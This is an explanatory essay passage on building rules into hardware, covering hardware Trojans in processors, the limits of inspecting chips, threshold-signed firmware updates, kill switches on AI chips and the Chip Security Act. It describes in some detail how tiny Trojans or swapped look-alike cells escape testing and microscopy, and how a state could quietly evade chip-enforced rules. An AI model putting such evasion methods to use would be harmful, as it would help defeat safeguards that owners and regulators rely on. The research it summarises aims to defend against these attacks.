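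A program written for the purpose can switch the wire fast enough to charge the capacitor. The Trojan then changes one bit in the processor, which gives that program the same rights as the operating system. On the delivery robot, the program could rewrite a speed limit kept in software, even a formally verified one, because the proof holds only if the processor works correctly. A separate limiter chip would still cut the motor's power.

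Yang and colleagues had a processor with this Trojan manufactured. The Trojan worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. None of five ordinary test programs triggered it. Measuring the chip's power use would not have helped much to detect it either, because in simulations the trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts, while readings for the whole chip varied by up to 3 microwatts around an average of 17,000 to 24,000 microwatts.

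The two Trojans are vulnerable to different checks. Yang and colleagues note that dopant changes leave little room for an elaborate trigger, so functional tests catch them more easily. Becker and colleagues note that optical inspection easily detects gates added after the layout is finished. A buyer worried about both has to test the chips and also look inside some of them.

### Gates that look the same

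Recent research has made inspecting the inside of a chip more reliable, but also less reassuring. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studied electron-microscope images of four chips with smallest features between 90 and 28 nanometres. The images show the chips from behind, with the vertical connections between layers visible as bright dots.

Designers assemble most digital chips from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one function. Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 images of each kind of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the dots. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells had the same pattern of dots but different functions. Many of the most similar pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

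An attacker can swap some cells in a chip's layout without moving a wire. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in the layout of a 28-nanometre version of a small open-source processor, and three in a 65-nanometre version. Either change made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture these chips, and a buyer who tested whether an ordinary program could read protected memory would notice the change at once. Making the change take effect only after a trigger would require many more swaps.

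A foundry employee with access to the layout files could replace them acting alone, or an intruder could replace them while the designer was sending them. The foundry would then make the altered chip through its normal production process. Signing the files would stop the intruder, but not an employee who alters them after the foundry has checked the signature.

The remedy is to tell the design software to avoid the nine kinds of cell in the five matching pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues did this, the 28-nanometre processor grew by only 0.013 per cent and used 0.022 per cent more power. An attacker could still insert the forbidden cells, but those cells would no longer look like the ones they replaced. In an earlier set of test chips with exchanged cells, the improved comparison found every change, although it also raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. The matching patterns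 were more common at the smallest feature size, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that trend to continue. Leading AI chips have much smaller features than any they studied.

Automatic checks of the design itself have done worse on realistic examples. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, generated Trojan-like patterns in industrial-scale circuits, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Defensive layout, which makes it harder to insert Trojans later, has also fallen short so far. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process from three attackers. Even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

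Electron microscopy destroys the chip it examines. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes a non-destructive method that works because silicon is transparent to infrared light. A slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip through its back while it is still soldered into a finished product. The camera can resolve features of about a micrometre, which is 36 times the size of the smallest features on a 28-nanometre chip. That should be enough to reveal a different chip in the case or a large added block, but not two swapped cells. Huang suggests combining the pictures with self-tests to detect smaller changes.

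### How many chips to open

Because the most reliable inspection ruins the chip, a buyer can apply it only to a sample. The formula for random inspections gives the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If a fraction *f* of a large delivery is altered, the buyer has to open

*n = log(0.05) / log(1 − f)*

chips, rounded up.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to open | Cost at $30,000 a chip |
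|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

For small fractions, *n* is roughly three divided by *f*. This assumes that the inspection always detects an altered chip. If it detects one only half the time, the buyer needs 598 chips rather than the 299 in the second row. If it never detects one, as with Dorschel's matching cells, no sample is large enough.

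The usefulness of sampling depends on where the attacker intervened. An altered mask prints the same change on every chip, so an inspector who can recognise the change needs to open only one. Sampling is therefore a strong defence against a foundry that alters a whole production run, but it does little against somebody who intercepts the 20 chips meant for one ministry. If those 20 were part of a production run of 100,000, a random sample of 2,995 would include at least one of them less than half the time.

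The sample also has to come from the delivered chips. A foundry that chose the samples could send good ones, just as people accused of diverting Super Micro servers allegedly showed inspectors a warehouse of replicas. For an AI chip with a separate guarantee processor, the buyer would want to take the samples after the two parts are assembled.

### Designs that expect a dishonest factory

An inspector can compare a chip with its design only if the design is available. The plans of the guarantee processor would be open source, so Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing them with scans of randomly chosen chips. Publishing the plans is realistic because the processor is small and contains few trade secrets. Nvidia would be unlikely to publish the layout of a whole AI chip.

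Another suggestion is to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of a regular grid of logic blocks that the buyer connects into a circuit after delivery. In a message quoted in *nasty attack vector to consider* (Johansson, 2014), Warren Kumari explains that the manufacturer should not be able to predict which block will do what, so it does not know where to put a Trojan. If the robot's maker placed the speed limiter at random in one of 1,000 positions on each chip, a Trojan aimed at one position would affect about ten robots in a fleet of 10,000. The regular grid may also make irregularities easier to spot in a scan.

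However, this defence undermines hardcoding, because most FPGAs load their circuit from rewritable memory. Anyone who can change that memory can change the rule, so the maker must again rely on signatures. Some FPGAs use antifuses and can be programmed only once, which fixes the rule after delivery. Neither kind protects the parts that every buyer uses in the same way, such as the input and output pins. A Trojan that held the output pin at "motor on" would override the limiter wherever it was on the chip.

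Petrie and Aarne's third suggestion is to buy processors from different makers, run the same program on all of them and compare the results. If three limiter processors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a Trojan, and Trojans in different processors can cooperate, the risk they pose depends on how many processors must agree before the motor gets power.

| Processors that must agree | Chance that Trojans can break the limit | Chance that Trojans can stop the robot |
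|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring all three processors to agree gives the best protection against speeding, but then a single Trojan can leave the robot standing in the road. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk of sabotage for AI chips: an attacker could use one bad processor to disrupt a rival's data centre. The circuit that compares the processors' outputs could also contain a Trojan. For the robot, three relays in series, one for each processor, would be enough, because the motor runs only if all three are closed.

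The figures depend heavily on the three makers' chips being compromised independently. If the same foundry produced all three chips and had a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all three contained Trojans. Voting also gives no protection against a malicious program that all three processors run, as happened with Triton.

### Recalls and updates

Moving a rule into hardware makes premise 7 more important, because the maker can replace a bad program remotely but has to recall a bad chip. In 1994 Intel offered to replace its Pentium processors because an accidental flaw occasionally gave wrong answers in division, and it set aside $475 million to do so. If somebody found a Trojan in the guarantee processors of 100,000 AI chips, and those processors were part of the chips, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. The owner would also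 have to wait months for a foundry to make new ones. In the meantime the regulator could either shut down the data centre or let it run under a rule that somebody might be able to switch off.

Software has a supply chain too, and known attacks on it outnumber known uses of hardware Trojans. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had added malicious code to an update of Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The company had signed the update without knowing what it contained, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. He found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program used in many versions of Linux. A contributor had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's maintainer before adding the backdoor.

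The XZ Utils and SolarWinds attacks could spread much faster than an altered chip, but the repairs could spread just as fast. Linux distributors withdrew the compromised version of XZ Utils within days. SolarWinds' customers could install a clean update, although that did not remove intruders who had already used the compromised one to get into other systems.

Software is also easier to check. All intact copies of a file have the same hash, so once experts have examined one copy, anyone can confirm in seconds that theirs is identical. Several people can also compile the published source code independently and compare the results with the maker's version. Such a comparison can reveal differences like the one in XZ, where part of the backdoor was in the released package but missing from the public source code. Complicated chips have no equivalent check, because taking one apart reveals little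 about a chip from another shipment. The robot's original limiter doesn't have this problem, because a technician can test the resistor in every robot without damaging anything.

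## Who can change or switch off a built-in rule

Signed firmware stops the delivery robot's owner from raising its speed limit, but whoever holds the signing key can still set the limit to anything. Premise 8 of the argument for hardcoding is that whoever may change the rule will not misuse that power. This premise matters more when the rule is well protected from the owner, because the owner cannot undo what the key holder does. On an ordinary computer, someone who dislikes an update can often go back to the old version, but rollback protection prevents this.

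The key holder can also switch the robot off by signing an update that sets the speed limit to 0 mph. A regulator has the same power over an AI chip that stops when its licence expires, because the regulator can withhold the next licence. Critics call this a kill switch. An honest key holder does not make it safe, because a thief may copy the key, an employee may take a bribe, or a court may order the holder to use it.

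### One key or five

The usual precaution is to divide the power among several parties. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure in which a chip accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. For the robot, the parties might be the maker, the county, an insurer, a testing laboratory and a pedestrians' association.

Suppose each key has a 5 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least three of the five is

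*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012*

where the 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing three or four keys out of five. Now suppose that each holder also has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when the robots need an update, perhaps because of a lost key or a lawsuit.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can change the rule | Chance that the holders cannot |
|---|---|---|
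| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures makes misuse extremely unlikely but blocks nearly a quarter of updates, including urgent repairs. Requiring any three of the five makes both misuse and blocked updates about 40 times less likely than with a single key.

But the keys are unlikely to be independent. The five holders may keep their keys in the same model of security device, so that one flaw exposes them all. If such a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of existing and being exploited, the three-of-five rule fails about 1.1 per cent of the time and the five-of-five rule about 1 per cent, so requiring two more signatures adds almost no protection. The holders may also sign whatever the maker's engineers send them. Four more signatures from people who had not read the code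 would not have stopped the malicious SolarWinds update.

### Updates that rival states must approve

For AI chips, the parties might be governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a basic arrangement in which the factory stores the public keys of several major states or blocs in each chip's guarantee processor, and every one of those states or blocs must sign any change to the rules. This protects each state from the others. But the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and each additional state slows agreement.

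Voting would avoid the veto but allow collusion. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone only if it has at least *n − k + 1* votes. The paper gives *n − k*, which is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of three, a state with two votes could not stop the others from slowing down the type of chip it mainly uses. The paper therefore predicts that major states will insist on a veto.

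The rules also have to be installed on the chips, and Petrie and Aarne point out that owners could refuse an update they disliked. In the basic arrangement, each version therefore expires after a period such as three months, and a chip without a valid version locks itself. But this lets any one state shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next version. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules would have a particular reason to refuse, because its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

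To prevent this, the paper proposes letting a majority of the states extend the current version without changing it. With three states, two could still threaten to withhold an extension from the third. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in some of its own data centres. Chips could report which version they run, but a state could claim that the chips in a secret data centre had been lost in transit. Another suggestion, which nobody has worked out in detail, is to keep each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions.

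An extension does not help if the current version has a flaw. If only one state knew how to exploit the flaw, it could veto the repair. The majority would then have to either stop their chips or keep running rules that constrained everyone except that state. According to the paper, this possibility might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

### Nvidia, China and the H20

The dispute over who should control AI chips became public in 2025. That May, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was planning a bill under which chips might not start in a restricted country, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. In the summer, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in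 which the regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The quoted passage doesn't name the experts or give any evidence.

Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the reply (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Reber denies that Nvidia's chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should. He says a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and recommends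 optional software under the user's control instead.

If one key can stop 100,000 chips, a thief needs only that key to stop them all. Dividing it among several holders lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Nvidia's chips already have a similar weakness, because they accept firmware that the company has signed. The main difference is that the owner can decline an update, so a thief with Nvidia's signing key would still have to get the malicious firmware onto the machine.

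Reber's objection to disabling chips without the user's knowledge and consent is weaker when applied to all built-in controls, because some are not secret. A buyer can know about a published rule and take it into account. Nvidia itself publicly announced the mining limit on its graphics cards, though owners had no official way to turn it off.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way to listen in. The government divided each chip's key between two agencies, NIST and the Treasury Department, so that neither could listen alone. Both belonged to the same administration, so they were poor examples of independent key holders. Matt Blaze of AT&T found the best-known flaw in 1994. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the data that identified the chip's key to the government, so a user could find false data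 that passed the check after about 65,000 tries, and then make encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt. The flaw did not let strangers listen, so it is better evidence that users can defeat a built-in control than that hackers can exploit one.

Nvidia's denial may well be true, but customers in China cannot check it, because the company keeps its chips' internal circuits secret.

### The Chip Security Act

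The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to becoming law, is meant to detect the smuggling of AI chips. It would show where the chips were but would not let anyone disable those that had been diverted, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025 with Foster among the sponsors, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

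The committee's text, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), counts software, firmware, hardware, physical measures and periodic audits at the customer's site as chip security mechanisms. Infobae also lists sworn statements by companies and location signals from the chips, such as timing checks that measure how quickly a chip responds. The Commerce Department would choose among these mechanisms, so the Act does not by itself require a hardcoded rule.

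Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, compares the deadlines with those in the first version of the bill. The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law, except in the last row.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
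| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if suitable | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be required until December 2030. Rehman also argues that audits should be random as well as periodic, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case support this argument.

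The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill three weeks before the vote. SIA (2026) called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that requiring them could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, the SIA, the computer industry association CCIA and other trade groups asked Congress to have the techniques evaluated with NIST's experts first. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six other companies wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill, arguing that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales.

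Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls that Nvidia's own staff did not share the SIA's doubts. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." He also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

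Nvidia's later conduct fits his account. Its location software, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 chips by 30 November 2026, and Nvidia is making it compulsory for some overseas cloud companies, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Reber had recommended optional software. Still, software that locates a cooperative customer's chips might not withstand tampering by a smuggler, so the SIA could be right that a tamper-resistant version is untested.

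The SIA's point about trust is harder to dismiss. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would make the US government appear to be tightening its control over American AI hardware. A foreign buyer who cannot inspect the chip has to take the government's word that the mechanism only reports a location.

The Act's supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. On 11 November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version already included the Chip Security Act, but two days later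 Newsroom America wrote that it was only under consideration.

Support grew in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, an allegation that China rejects. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the chip bills, so the Act was not law on that date. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

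Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it could connect. Whoever issued the licences could stop a chip by refusing it a licence, so the objections to kill switches would apply much more directly to that bill than to the Chip Security Act.

### Open designs and published rules

People who want enforceable rules on AI chips reply that the controls need not be secret or belong to one government. Davidad says a flexHEG device (an AI chip with built-in, updatable rules) should guarantee that nobody can use it to read or alter the owner's data, even after later updates, and that only openly disclosed rules can stop a computation. In this design, a quorum (a required number of key holders) must approve each update. It can also change the quorum itself, so control could begin with one government and later pass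 to many. An update can permanently rule out certain kinds of future rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that if several major states had to approve every rule, no single state could easily use the system for its own political goals.

The privacy guarantee is the most convincing part, because Davidad wants the device to work behind a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in but not out. The device could receive new rules from a satellite but send nothing back. Even somebody who stole all the signing keys could only loosen the rules or stop the computation, not copy the owner's data through that connection. However, a chip used to answer customers' questions has to send the answers out, so a complete diode suits only isolated systems. It would also prevent the chip from sending a regulator evidence about its use, which Petrie and colleagues now expect at least early versions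 will need to do.

Openness is harder to achieve than privacy. Anyone could read the published plans of a guarantee processor, but very few owners could judge them. Comparing a finished chip with its plans in enough detail also usually destroys the chip, so most owners would have to trust an auditor. Rival states could each appoint their own auditor to choose which chips to inspect, but a small company would not have the influence to do this.

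The rules need auditing too. Davidad would allow them to contain confidential data used in safety tests, so an owner might have to obey a rule without being able to read all of it. There could also be other rules the owner has not seen. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves somebody approved an update, but proving that nobody approved a different one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key.

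As a partial remedy, chips could reject any update that had not been in a public register for at least a week, which would give auditors time to examine it. This delay conflicts with Davidad's wish for rules that can change as often as every ten minutes in an AI emergency. If each of five key holders had an even chance of responding within ten minutes, at least three would do so half the time and all five only about 3 per cent of the time. None of them could study much code in that time. The designers could allow a quick emergency stop that needs fewer signatures and lapses after a day, but anyone who had obtained those keys could sign a new stop every day.

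### Orders to the key holder

A government can order even an honest key holder to change a built-in rule. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares Nvidia's statement with Apple's resistance to the FBI after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. In 2016 the FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it accepted only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software without the erase feature. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone with outside help, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

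Apple was a useful target because it could use its key to remove the rule. If the phone had accepted updates only after its owner entered the passcode, Apple could not have complied. Dividing the key among companies in several countries also gives some protection, because a court can directly compel only the holders in its jurisdiction. But a government can put pressure on a foreign company through its local offices or by threatening its export licences. If three of the five holders depended on the American market, the US government alone might be able to pressure enough of them.

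The number of signatures also has to suit the kind of decision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an operating licence from any one of several major states could keep a chip running. The chip would then stop only if all those states refused, so one government could not disable it out of spite. But a single lenient state could keep smuggled chips working.

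### When the key holders agree on a bad rule

Requiring more signatures doesn't prevent an unjust rule if every keyholder wants it. Governments that agree on little else might all want chips to block software for publishing anonymously, and most people affected by the rule would not hold a key. Petrie and colleagues' argument about several states applies to a rule that serves one state's politics, but not to a rule that suits all of them.

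The international proposal includes some limits on this power. It recommends that governments restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips and leave personal devices alone. Small groups of chips could remain permanently free to run any computation, a guarantee the paper compares to a bill of rights but calls technically very challenging for early versions. Another safeguard is a ratchet that allows rules to be loosened but never tightened. This protects owners from later abuse, but it also prevents stricter rules when a new danger appears. A ban on future rules that favour particular states would be more flexible, but it may not be possible to define "favour" precisely enough for a chip to check.

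Requiring unanimity makes mistakes hard to correct. If each of five states had an 80 per cent chance of admitting that a rule was wrong, independently of the others, all five would admit it only a third of the time, while at least three would do so 94 per cent of the time. The owner could not escape the rule by letting it expire, because in the basic arrangement the chip locks when its rules expire.

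Chips that only verify compliance with a rule give governments much less power than chips that enforce it. An owner who receives an unlawful demand for proof can refuse, and the chip keeps working while a court or a negotiator settles the matter. But a company or state that doesn't mind being caught can break the rule.

The delivery robot's designers can limit the key holder's power as well as the owner's. The county could have a key that sets the speed limit but cannot alter the driving program, and the limiter's circuit could accept only values between 3 and 12 mph. A thief with that key, or an official with a grudge, could then slow a company's robots to walking pace but not strand them. The maker could still strand them, because it signs the driving program. Also, if a fleet's brakes proved faulty, the county could no longer stop every robot by setting the limit to zero.
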